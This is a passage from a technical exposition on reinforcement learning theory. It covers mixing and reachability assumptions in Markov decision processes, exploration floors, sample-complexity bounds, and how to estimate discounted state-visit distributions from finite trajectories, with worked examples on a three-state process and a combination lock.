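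| Actions in states 1, 2, 3 | Recurrent class | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| aaa, bbb | all three states | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) |
| aab, bab | 2 and 3 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| baa, bba | 1 and 3 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) |
| aba, abb (cycling) | 1 and 2, with period 2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

Every policy has a single recurrent class, so the process is unichain. It is also communicating, with diameter 2. Yet six of the eight policies eventually stop visiting one state, and the cycling policy never mixes.

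### From every policy to some policy

The usual assumptions, roughly from strongest to weakest, fare as follows.

| Assumption | Three-state process |
|---|---|
| Every policy satisfies bounded-time reachability with the same T and δ | fails |
| Every policy is irreducible | fails |
| The MDP is unichain | holds |
| Every policy with an exploration floor mixes and reaches every state | holds |
| Some policy is irreducible | holds |

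Common constants for every policy imply everything else in the table. If every policy is irreducible, then the MDP is unichain and some policy is irreducible, but neither of these two weaker conditions implies the other. If we add to the process a fourth state that leads to state 1 and that no state leads to, the MDP is still unichain, but no policy is irreducible. If we instead add a third action that stays put in every state, the random policy still reaches every state, but a policy that always stays put has three recurrent classes, so the MDP is no longer unichain.

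Papers define "ergodic" differently. Wei and colleagues call an MDP ergodic if every stationary policy induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call a policy ergodic if its chain has a well-defined stationary distribution. They warn that in a unichain MDP some policies may never visit some states, and that no policy may be able to visit every state quickly.

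Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, work with uniformly ergodic MDPs, in which every deterministic policy has a finite mixing time, and write $t_{\text{mix}}$ for the largest of these times. This condition is weaker than the one in the top row of the table because it allows transient states, such as state 2 in the one-way door chain. The three-state process is not uniformly ergodic because the cycling policy makes $t_{\text{mix}}$ infinite.

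### Constants that depend on the policy

If every stationary policy in a finite MDP satisfies bounded-time reachability, each with its own T and δ, then there are also a single T and δ that work for all of them. By Wielandt's bound, every entry of $P_\pi^T$ is positive for every policy when $T = (S-1)^2+1$. The smallest entry varies continuously with the action probabilities, and the stationary policies form a closed and bounded set, so this entry has a positive minimum over all policies, which can serve as δ.

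The argument fails for a set of policies that does not contain its own limits. An important example is the set of policies that give every action a positive probability, however small. If the learner follows the cycling policy but takes the other action with probability ε in every state, then the largest possible δ at $T = 2$ is $\varepsilon^2/2$, and the long-run share of state 3 is $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$. Each of these policies reaches every state, but both numbers go to zero as ε does, so no single T and δ work for all of them.

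A learner that explores less and less moves through exactly such a set. Suppose it starts in state 1 and takes the other action with probability $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t = 1, 2, \dots$ The probability that it never leaves states 1 and 2 is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac12 .$$

In half of all runs the learner never reaches state 3, although each policy it used would have visited that state repeatedly if the learner had kept using that policy. If the learner instead explores with probability $1/(t+1)$, it reaches state 3 with probability 1, but the expected time to reach it is infinite.

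### Switching between good policies

Common constants do not make switching safe either. "Always a" and "always b" are mirror images with states 1 and 2 swapped, so both satisfy bounded-time reachability with $T = 4$ and $\delta = 1/8$. Now let the learner alternate between them, starting in state 1 with action a. It moves to state 2, takes b, returns to state 1, and never reaches state 3. Over two steps the transition matrix is

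$$P_a P_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1/4 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has two recurrent classes. A learner that starts in state 2 or 3 is in one of those two states at every even time. Its long-run shares are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), compared with (1/2, 1/2, 0) for a start in state 1. Two policies that each forget the start within a few steps thus combine into a process that remembers it for ever.

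In 1963 Jacob Wolfowitz gave a condition that rules this out. If every product of matrices from a finite set of transition matrices, of any length and in any order, has a single recurrent class, which is aperiodic, then the differences between the rows of a product shrink to zero at a geometric rate as the product gets longer, whatever the order. It is not enough for each matrix to have this property by itself, as $P_a P_b$ shows.

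The proof depends on which entries of a product are zero. Only finitely many patterns of zeros are possible, say $N$, so two of the first $N+1$ partial products of any sequence must have the same pattern. Call them $X$ and $XY$. Multiplying by $Y$ again doesn't change the pattern, so $XY^k$ has the same pattern as $X$ for every $k$. By assumption $Y$ has one aperiodic class, so for large $k$ some column of $Y^k$ contains no zeros. The same column of $XY^k$, and therefore of $X$, also contains no zeros. All rows of $X$ therefore overlap, and by the minorization argument $X$ shrinks the distance between the distributions from any two starts. Cutting the sequence into blocks like $X$, none longer than $N$ steps, gives the geometric rate.

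The constants are poor, since even three states allow 343 patterns. The set must also be finite, because otherwise the overlap could shrink from block to block, as it can for a learner that explores less and less. The condition concerns only whether the influence of the starting state fades over time, so the one-way door chain satisfies it.

A simpler remedy is to change policies less often. If the learner holds "always a" for four steps, then "always b" for four steps, and so on, it ends each block in any given state with probability at least 1/8. Wei and colleagues' algorithm for ergodic MDPs likewise keeps the policy fixed within each episode. The episode length is on the order of the largest mixing time multiplied by the largest average return time, up to logarithmic factors. But the learner must know a bound on these times to choose the block length.

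### An exploration floor

A learner can also switch as often as it likes if it never stops exploring. Suppose that every policy it uses gives every action a probability of at least $p_{\inf} > 0$ in every state. This lower bound is an exploration floor, and some authors call the requirement persistence of excitation. Let $A$ be the number of actions and $P_u$ the matrix of the random policy, which gives each action probability $1/A$. Then

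$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a p(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \;\ge\; p_{\inf} \sum_a p(s' \mid s,a) = p_{\inf} A \, P_u(s,s').$$

Every entry of $P_\pi$ is at least a fixed fraction of the same entry of $P_u$. All entries are nonnegative, so the inequalities multiply. If the random policy satisfies bounded-time reachability with constants $(T, \delta_u)$, then for any policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ with this floor

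$$\big(P_{\pi_1} P_{\pi_2} \cdots P_{\pi_T}\big)(i,j) \;\ge\; (p_{\inf} A)^T P_u^T(i,j) \;\ge\; (p_{\inf} A)^T \delta_u . \tag{4}$$

The learner may even choose each policy after seeing the trajectory so far, because every path of $T$ steps still has at least $(p_{\inf}A)^T$ times its probability under the random policy. The floor therefore replaces a condition on many policies, and on every order in which the learner might use them, with a condition on the random policy, which is easy to write down.

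In the three-state process the random policy has $T = 2$ and $\delta_u = 1/8$. With $p_{\inf} = 0.05$ the bound is

$$(0.05 \times 2)^2 \times \tfrac18 = 0.00125 .$$

No larger constant works. If the cycling policy with this floor prefers a in state 3, the process can get from state 1 to state 2 in exactly two steps only by going through state 3. This requires the unlikely action at both steps and a transition with probability 1/2, so the probability is $0.05 \times 0.05 \times 1/2$, which equals the constant.

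Under any policy with the same floor, the next state is state 3 with probability at least 0.05 from anywhere. The distance between the state distributions from any two starts therefore shrinks by at least 5% at each step and is at most 1/4 after 28 steps, even if the policy changes at every step. Using 0.00125 as δ in the previous section's bound on the mixing time gives a much weaker bound of 738 steps. The cycling policy with this floor mixes in 14 steps.

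Exploration lowers the achievable reward. If each step in state 3 gives a reward of 1, the best policies take b in state 1 and a in state 2, and average 2/3 per step. With a floor of 0.05, the best possible average is about 0.655.

### The price on a combination lock

The factor $(p_{\inf}A)^T$ does little harm at $T = 2$ but a great deal at $T = 20$. Take, for example, a combination lock in which the learner has two actions in each state. The correct one moves it one state further, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. If the lock takes 20 correct choices in a row, a learner that chooses at random opens it at the first attempt with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A learner with a floor of 0.05 that favours the wrong action in every state does so with probability $0.05^{20}$, about $10^{-26}$. Yet the diameter is only 20, because a learner that knows the combination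 can get from any state to any other in at most 20 steps.

Targeted exploration can avoid the need for exponentially many steps. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory*, tested an algorithm called STEEL on locks with 20, 30 and 40 states. The learner saw 512 bits instead of the state itself, and most of those bits were noise correlated over time. STEEL repeats a sequence of actions guaranteed to take it out of the part of the process it already knows. Because the moves are deterministic, the repetition ends in a loop, which STEEL adds to its map. It found the correct transitions in every run, using about 1.9, 4.3 and 7.9 million steps on one fixed lock of each size.

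On the smallest lock, which has 20 states, random choices would take about a million steps on average to reach the last state, so STEEL has no advantage in reaching it, although it also has to learn which observations belong to which state. With 40 states, random choices would take about $10^{12}$ steps on average, while STEEL needs only about four times as many as it did with 20. But STEEL relies on deterministic moves, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that even rare deviations can break it.

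### Results that assume every policy mixes

In return for the strong assumption, theorists get sharp bounds. Wang and colleagues consider a learner with a generative model, which is a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action the learner asks about. In a uniformly ergodic MDP, they find a policy whose long-run reward per step is within ε of the best, using a number of samples of order

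$$\frac{S A\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. This matches a lower bound that Jin and Sidford proved in 2021, so no algorithm can do better in general by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier upper bounds had either $t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^3$.

The method replaces the long-run problem with a discounted one in which $1-\gamma$ is of order $\varepsilon/t_{\text{mix}}$. Discounted values are larger than average rewards by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in them is acceptable. For general discounted MDPs, an accuracy of $\varepsilon'$ takes order $SA(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\varepsilon'^2$ samples. Substituting the acceptable error for $\varepsilon'$ gives order $SA(1-\gamma)^{-1}/\varepsilon^2$, or $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^3$. If every policy mixes, $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}(1-\gamma)^{-2}/\varepsilon'^2$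 samples are enough, and the same substitution gives $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

A generative model removes the problem of reaching states, since the learner can sample transitions from any state. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2019) studies a learner that instead follows a single trajectory in a uniformly ergodic MDP. After $n$ steps, the learner's total reward falls short of the best policy's by order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}} S A n}$, up to logarithms. The shortfall per step is therefore below ε after about $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same order as with a generative model.

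As Ortner says, the algorithm is impractical because it evaluates each of the $A^S$ deterministic policies separately. Its guarantee also holds only when $n$ is at least $S^3A\,(152\, t_{\text{mix}}/\mu_{\min}^2)^2$ times a squared logarithm, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive stationary probability under any policy. With three states, two actions, $t_{\text{mix}} = 3$ and $\mu_{\min} = 1/4$, this is almost three billion steps, even without the logarithmic factor. The learner must also know an upper bound on $t_{\text{mix}}$, and Ortner's way of guessing one can add a loss that is exponential in $t_{\text{mix}}$.

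A maximum over all policies is a crude measure. If the three-state process gives a reward of 1 in state 3, the best policies mix in two steps, but $t_{\text{mix}}$ is infinite because of the cycling policy, which gets no reward. Kearns and Singh avoid this problem by measuring only the policies that the learner is compared with. For any $T$, their learner does nearly as well as the best policy whose average reward settles within $T$ steps, and the time it needs is polynomial in $T$, the number of states and the required accuracy. Some dependence on $T$ is unavoidable. If reaching a large reward requires a transition that has probability 0.001 per step, even the best policy takes about 1,000 steps to start collecting it.

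Another replacement for $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the span $H$, the largest difference between two starting states, under any optimal policy, in total reward relative to the long-run average. Wang and colleagues note that $H \le 8t_{\text{mix}}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. In the three-state process with its reward in state 3, $H$ is only 4/3. The span is well defined in every weakly communicating MDP, but the bounds known for that class in 2023 were worse, of order $SAH/\varepsilon^3$ or $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

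### When the assumption concerns the learner's own policies

Many analyses of learning algorithms assume that one mixing rate holds for every policy the algorithm might produce, or at least every policy it does produce. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, object that this is circular, because checking the assumption requires knowing how the sequence of policies behaves, and the proof that the sequence behaves well uses the assumption.

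In some processes, the assumption fails exactly when the algorithm converges to the optimal policy. Suppose the three-state process gives a reward of 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The cycling policy is then optimal, with an average reward of 1/2 per step. As a learner approaches this policy by taking the other action with ever smaller probability ε, the mixing times of its policies grow like 0.69/ε, so no single mixing rate holds for all of them.

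Hamza and Chen prove a similar conflict for a condition that is common in analyses with function approximation. When the learner keeps a separate value for each state and action, the condition requires every action's probability to stay above a fixed positive number. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy must eventually drop the inferior actions, so it violates the condition.

Their own analysis assumes only that some policy induces an irreducible chain. Nobody has to know or follow that policy. This assumption is enough because of the step behind (4). If a policy $\pi_b$ gives every action a positive probability, then for any policy $\pi$ there is an $\alpha > 0$ with $P_{\pi_b} \ge \alpha P_\pi$ in every entry. Any path possible under $\pi$ is therefore possible under $\pi_b$, so if one policy induces an irreducible chain, every policy with full support does too.

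The learner follows such a $\pi_b$ for the whole run while improving a different policy. In this actor-critic method, the actor is the policy being improved, and the critic estimates the value of each action in each state. At every step, the critic updates its estimate for the state and action just observed, and the actor shifts slightly towards the actions with the highest estimated values. Because $\pi_b$ determines every action taken, the learner can still reach state 3 even as the actor approaches the cycling policy.

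The chain under $\pi_b$ may still be periodic, as in the warehouse with seasons. Hamza and Chen remove the periodicity by making the chain lazy, meaning that the learner processes each observation a random number of times before moving to the next. This leaves the stationary distribution unchanged.

The number of samples needed for an expected error below ε is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate up to the logarithm. The proof tracks the actor's and critic's errors together. At every step, each error shrinks but also gains a contribution from the other. If the actor moves slowly enough compared with the critic, the shrinkage outweighs these contributions. An earlier analysis in the paper's comparison, which also updates the actor and critic at every step along one trajectory and reaches a global optimum, needed order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples.

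The constants show where the difficulty has gone. Even in the better of their two versions, the bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{14}\; \pi_{b,\min}^4 \; \mu_{b,\min}^4},$$

where $\pi_{b,\min}$ is the smallest action probability under $\pi_b$ and $\mu_{b,\min}$ the smallest stationary probability. For the random policy in the three-state process, the two probabilities contribute $8^4 = 4096$. On the lock with 20 correct choices, the last state has a stationary probability of at most one in a million, which alone contributes at least $10^{24}$. And at $\gamma = 0.9$ the discount contributes $10^{14}$ in any process. Hamza and Chen think the dependence on the discount and on the numbers of states and actions can probably be improved. As it stands, the theorem establishes the rate under a very weak assumption but does not give a usable sample size.

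### When there is no way back

The assumption that some policy is irreducible is the weakest possible if the learner has to keep visiting every state. Hamza and Chen prove this with a graph that has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever some action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with positive probability. If the graph has a path from every state to every other, the random policy is irreducible. So if no policy is irreducible, there are two states $s$ and $s'$ with no path from $s$ to $s'$. A trajectory that visited both infinitely often would have to follow such a path. Hence no algorithm can visit every state infinitely often on one trajectory, however it chooses its actions. The argument also shows that some policy is irreducible exactly when the MDP is communicating.

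Levine and colleagues argue that mutual reachability is necessary even if the learner does not need infinitely many visits and only has to work out all the transitions once, from a single trajectory without resets. They consider processes with deterministic transitions and at least two actions. Suppose that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to a state from which $s$ is unreachable. When the learner first arrives in $s$, it takes at least one of the $A$ actions with probability at least $1/A$. If that action is $a$, the learner cannot return to $s$ after taking it and never observes what the other actions do there. If it is another action $b$, consider a second process that is identical except that $a$ and $b$ have swapped effects in $s$. The two processes behave identically until the learner acts in $s$, so it takes $b$ with the same probability in the second process, where $b$ is the action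 with no return. In either case, there is a process in which the learner misses some of the transitions with probability at least $1/A$.

A learner can avoid this requirement if it knows in advance which action has no return, because it can leave that action until last. The requirement also does not apply if the learner doesn't need to know the whole process. A state that no policy can return to, such as the fourth state added to the example above, does not lower long-run reward. This is why weakly communicating MDPs allow such states. Wei and colleagues cite a result that weak communication is necessary for a learner to approach the best long-run reward.

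Kearns and Singh ask for even less in the discounted case. After a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the required accuracy, their learner has to stop in some state with a policy that is nearly optimal from there. It does not need to be able to return to earlier states. Suppose that in the process of Santos and colleagues, one of the two states that the agent can never leave gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. A learner that ends up in the state without reward satisfies the guarantee, because no policy could earn any reward from there.

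## Estimating visits from many separate trajectories

A learner that can restart does not need to be able to return from every state. Suppose it follows one policy for $K$ independent trajectories, drawing each first state from the same distribution, and wants to estimate the discounted state-visit distribution $d_\gamma$ for that starting distribution. It still gets an error bound even if the induced chain is periodic, has several recurrent classes or never mixes.

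### A bound that needs no mixing

From trajectory $k$ the learner computes its discounted share of time in each state,

$$X_k(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{trajectory } k \text{ is in } s \text{ at time } t\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the indicator is the probability of being in $s$ at time $t$, so the expected value of $X_k(s)$ is exactly $d_\gamma(s)$. The average $\hat d = \frac1K \sum_k X_k$ is therefore unbiased for every $K$. Successive states within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, because the argument needs independence only between trajectories.

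Since $X_k(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than itself, and its variance is at most $d_\gamma(s)(1-d_\gamma(s))$. Averaging $K$ trajectories divides the variance by $K$. An expected absolute error is never larger than the standard deviation, so if $V$ is the sum of the variances of $X_k(s)$ over all states,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d - d_\gamma\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_s \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,X_k(s)}{K}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S V}{K}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S}{K}}. \tag{5}$$

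The left side is the expected L1 error (the sum of absolute differences), which is twice the expected total variation distance. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because $V \le 1 - \sum_s d_\gamma(s)^2 < 1$. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) proves the bound $\sqrt{k/n}$ in nearly the same way for $n$ independent draws from a distribution on $k$ values. Its argument applies here because the shares from one trajectory, like the record of a single draw, are nonnegative and add up to 1.

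Mixing still helps by lowering $V$. For the random policy in the three-state process, started in state 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, $V$ is about 0.020 because most of the noise averages out within each trajectory. With 100 trajectories, the expected L1 error is then at most 0.024, while $\sqrt{S/K}$ is 0.173. In the process with two states that the agent never leaves, the noise cannot average out this way. If the first action leads to each of these states with probability 1/2, then $V = \gamma^2/2 = 0.405$, and the bound for 100 trajectories is 0.110.

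A bound on the expected error does not exclude an unlucky sample. Replacing one trajectory by another changes the L1 error by at most $2/K$, and McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity can stray above its mean. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\hat d - d_\gamma\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\eta)}{K}}. \tag{6}$$

Here η denotes the failure probability, since δ already denotes the reachability constant. For shares of state-action pairs, $SA$ replaces $S$ in both bounds. Neither bound contains a mixing time, but *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) bounds visit frequencies along a single run in terms of the spectral gap, which measures how fast the chain mixes.

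### Cutting trajectories short

In practice a trajectory stops after some number of steps $H$. The first $H$ steps carry a total weight of $1-\gamma^H$, and the learner usually rescales its shares so that they add up to 1 again. Let $d_{<H}$ be the expected value of these rescaled shares, and $d_{\ge H}$ the discounted distribution over the steps that the learner never sees. Then

$$d_\gamma = (1-\gamma^H)\, d_{<H} + \gamma^H d_{\ge H}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{<H} - d_\gamma = \gamma^H\,(d_{<H} - d_{\ge H}).$$

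The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the bias is at most $2\gamma^H$. The noise bounds (5) and (6) still hold for deviations from $d_{<H}$.

More trajectories do not reduce this bias. A common rule of thumb is to stop after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. Stopping there leaves out 36% of the weight, and the bias can be as large as 0.72. With 100 steps, the bias is at most 0.012. *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2023) points out that an estimator with a fixed trajectory length does not converge to the right value however much data it uses. The length has to grow with the amount of data, though only logarithmically.

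They also compare rescaling the weights with leaving them as they are, and find that neither is always better. For example, when the cycling policy starts in state 3 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the true share of state 3 is 0.182, nearly all of it from the first few steps. With trajectories of 10 steps, the unscaled estimate of that share has an expected value of 0.182, but rescaling raises it to 0.279 because it treats the missing steps as if they resembled the observed ones. Over all three states, however, rescaling has the lower L1 bias, 0.19 compared with 0.35.

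A learner can avoid the bias altogether by stopping at random. If it restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ after each state and records only the last state before each restart, every recorded state is an independent draw from exactly $d_\gamma$. Each draw takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. This wastes most of the observed states, and for $N$ steps in total the error is of order $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)}$. Averaging over all the states instead gives an error of order

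$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(1-\beta\gamma)}},$$

where β runs from 0 for a chain that mixes in one step to 1 for a chain that never mixes. Metelli and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If β is 1, the two rates are the same, and the extra states are worth nothing in the worst case. In simulations with a family of small chains and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, averaging all states had the smallest error in every setting.

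### How many trajectories

Santos and colleagues prove a bound for any goal $f(d)$ that depends on the visits and changes by at most $L$ times the L1 distance between two distributions. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$|f(\hat d) - f(d_\gamma)| \;\le\; L\left(\sqrt{\frac{2SA\ln(2H/\eta)}{K}} + 2\gamma^H\right).$$

With 20 state-action pairs, $\gamma = 0.95$, $H = 100$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the second term is 0.012. The table gives the number of trajectories that reduces the noise to 0.1.

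| Requirement | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Expected error at most 0.1, by (5) | 2,000 |
| Error at most 0.1 with probability 95%, by (6) | 4,800 |
| The same, by the bound of Santos and colleagues | 33,000 |

The factor of seven between the last two rows comes from the proof. Santos and colleagues first bound the error in the distribution at each time step. The error in $\hat d$ is at most a weighted average of these errors, which they replace with the largest one. To make all 100 time steps accurate at once, they divide the failure probability among them, which puts $H$ inside the logarithm. With one time step instead of 100, their formula would give 14,800 trajectories. The remaining factor of three arises because their logarithm multiplies the number of pairs, whereas in (6) the two are separate terms.

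The difference grows with trajectory length. For fixed $K$, their bound goes to infinity as $H$ does, even though longer trajectories reduce the bias and leave (6) unchanged. A user who followed their bound might shorten trajectories to improve the guarantee, but this would mostly add bias.

Counting steps may be a fairer way to compare sampling methods than counting trajectories. At 100 steps each, 4,800 trajectories take 480,000 steps. Taking 4,800 draws by random stopping gives the same guarantee without truncation bias, and uses about 96,000 steps on average.

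### States that trajectories seldom reach

Restarts make mixing unnecessary, but the learner still has to reach a state in order to observe it. Suppose a single trajectory visits state $s$ with probability $p$. The probability that all $K$ trajectories miss it is $(1-p)^K \le e^{-pK}$, so

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{p}$$

trajectories are enough to see it with probability $1-\eta$. For $p = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.05$ this is about 3,000, and hardly fewer would do. On the combination lock with 20 correct choices, a learner that chooses at random and restarts after each attempt needs about 3.1 million attempts for the same 95% chance of opening it once. Stopping early makes this worse, since a trajectory of 19 moves can never open the lock.

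Bounded-time reachability gives a lower bound on $p$. If the condition holds with constants $(T, \delta)$, a trajectory of $T$ steps visits any given state with probability at least $\delta$, and $\ln(S/\eta)/\delta$ trajectories are enough to visit every state with probability at least $1-\eta$. For the random policy, with $T = 2$ and $\delta = 1/8$, this gives 33 trajectories of two steps each. Under the same condition, every discounted share is at least $\gamma^T\delta$, because from time $T$ onwards the process is in each state with probability at least $\delta$.

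Without such a condition, a small total error says little about any rare state. Berend and Kontorovich use an exact formula that shows how little rare items matter to the total. For independent draws, a state whose share $q$ is below $1/K$ adds

$$2q(1-q)^K$$

to the expected L1 error. Half of this comes from missing the state and half from overestimating it when it does appear, since a single draw already gives it a share of $1/K$. Suppose that 100 states have a share of 0.0001 each. In 1,000 draws the learner sees only about ten of them, but together they contribute just 0.018 to the expected error.

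How much an error in a rarely visited state's share matters depends on how the learner uses the estimate. If rewards are between 0 and 1, missing a state with a 0.0001 share of visits changes the estimated average reward by at most 0.0001. If the state is a failure with a penalty of 10,000 per step, it adds 1 to the average penalty, and an estimate of zero omits all of it. In the entropy method of Hazan and colleagues, underestimating a share by half raises the reward by 0.69, however small the share is.

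Such uses need relative accuracy, meaning an error that is small compared with the share itself. The number of trajectories this takes depends on $p$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared mean of $X_k(s)$ is at most $p$ times the mean of its square, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,X_k(s)}{d_\gamma(s)^2} \;\ge\; \frac1p - 1.$$

Reducing the estimate's standard deviation to 10% of the true share therefore requires at least $100\,(1/p - 1)$ trajectories. With $p = 0.001$ this is 99,900, more than thirty times the number needed to see the state at least once. The variance bound used for (5) shows that $100/d_\gamma(s)$ trajectories always suffice. This number is much larger than the lower bound if trajectories reach the state late or leave it quickly, because the state's discounted share is then far below $p$.

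### When the number of trajectories changes the goal

The number of trajectories can affect the learner's objective as well as how well the learner knows $d_\gamma$. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trading strategy that an investor will use only once. The investor cares about the outcome of that run and has little interest in an average over runs that never take place.

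They study episodes of fixed length and distinguish two goals, stated here as quantities to minimise. The infinite-trials goal is $f(d_\pi)$, which applies $f$ to the expected visits under policy π. The finite-trials goal is

$$f_K(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat d)\big],$$

which applies $f$ to the visits in $K$ actual trajectories and then averages the result. If $f$ is linear, as with ordinary rewards, the two are equal for every $K$, because the expected value of $\hat d$ is $d_\pi$. If $f$ is convex, as with negative entropy or the distance to an expert's visits, Jensen's inequality gives $f_K(\pi) \ge f(d_\pi)$. A set of trajectories that are each unbalanced can have a balanced average, and only the finite-trials goal registers the imbalance.

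Santos and colleagues extend the question to infinitely long trajectories and show how large the gap must be. They assume that $f$ is strongly convex, so that for some $c > 0$

$$f(x) \ge f(y) + \nabla f(y)^\top (x-y) + \frac c2 \|x-y\|_2^2 .$$

Put $x = \hat d$ and $y = d_\pi$ and take expected values. The middle term disappears because $\hat d$ is unbiased, and the expected squared distance is $V/K$. Hence

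$$f_K(\pi) - f(d_\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{cV}{2K}.$$

The gap thus shrinks no faster than $1/K$, and its size depends on $V$, the same sum of variances as in (5). For $f(d) = \sum_s d(s)^2$, which is smallest when the visits are evenly spread, $c = 2$ and the gap is exactly $V/K$.

With this goal, the gap is easy to compute for the absorbing process, where the agent enters one of two states with probability 1/2 each and never leaves it. With the starting state listed first, the expected discounted shares are $(1-\gamma,\ \gamma/2,\ \gamma/2)$, but a single trajectory has shares $(1-\gamma,\ \gamma,\ 0)$ or $(1-\gamma,\ 0,\ \gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the infinite-trials value is $0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415$, and the single-trial value is $0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82$. The table compares this process with the random policy in the three-state process.

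| Process and type of share | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Infinite trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing, γ = 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.415 |
| Absorbing, long-run | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Random policy, γ = 0.9 | 0.376 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Random policy, long-run | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The last row has no gap because every infinitely long trajectory of the random policy has the same long-run shares, so $V$ is zero. Santos and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes for any stationary policy in a unichain MDP if $f$ is continuous and bounded. With several recurrent classes, the gap can remain even for long-run shares. For strongly convex goals, it is again at least of order $1/K$ whenever the class a trajectory enters is random. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the difference between the two goals fades over an infinite horizon. This is true in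 the unichain average case but not in general.

Santos and colleagues tested three small MDPs with deterministic transitions, each with a different goal: maximum entropy, imitation of a fixed policy, and a quadratic goal in the absorbing process. They ran each setting with 100 random seeds. With discounting, the finite-trials value could be far from the infinite-trials value, and the two were close only when there were many trajectories and each was long. As γ approached 1, with infinitely long trajectories, the gap vanished in the first two processes but remained in the absorbing one. None of the three MDPs is unichain, but the policies tested in the first two have only one recurrent class, so whether there is a gap depends on the policy as well as the MDP. With the noisy transitions described earlier, all three MDPs became unichain and only the discounted gaps remained.

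The long-run result, however, is about infinite trajectories. If the agent in the absorbing process leaves its state with probability 0.001 per step, the process is unichain and the theorem gives a gap of zero. But a 100-step trajectory stays in one state throughout with probability 0.90, so most of the gap remains at that length.

### Planning for a single trajectory

A policy that is best for the infinite-trials goal may be a poor choice for someone who will run it once. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from this mistake for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps by

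$$4LH\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4H/\eta)}{K}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. For a single episode the bound says nothing useful. With three states, six steps, $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$ it is about 146, although no two values of such a goal can differ by more than 2. Their case that the loss matters in practice therefore depends on examples. In one of these, the agent has six steps to spread its visits over three states. A policy that remembers its path achieves an even spread in every episode. The best policy for the infinite-trials goal randomises in all three states, so in some episodes the spread is uneven.

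Memory helps because the agent can see which states it has neglected, whereas a stationary policy can only balance its visits on average. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that the same advantage exists with discounting. In some processes, a policy that changes over time is better than every stationary one, and a policy that depends on the whole history is better still. The agent can store this history as its current state and a running total of its discounted visits to each state-action pair. Including these totals in the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP whose only cost comes at the end, but the number of possible totals grows combinatorially with the length of the trajectory.

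This growth reflects a real difficulty, because finding the best single-trial policy is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target $k$. The agent passes through one state for each number and decides whether to include it. Its objective is to minimise the squared difference between the chosen total and $k$, written as a function of the state visits, so some policy reaches zero exactly when such a subset exists. This objective is smooth and convex, so the problem remains hard even when objectives are restricted to that class. A standard optimisation solver can handle the infinite-trials version of a convex objective if the transitions are known.

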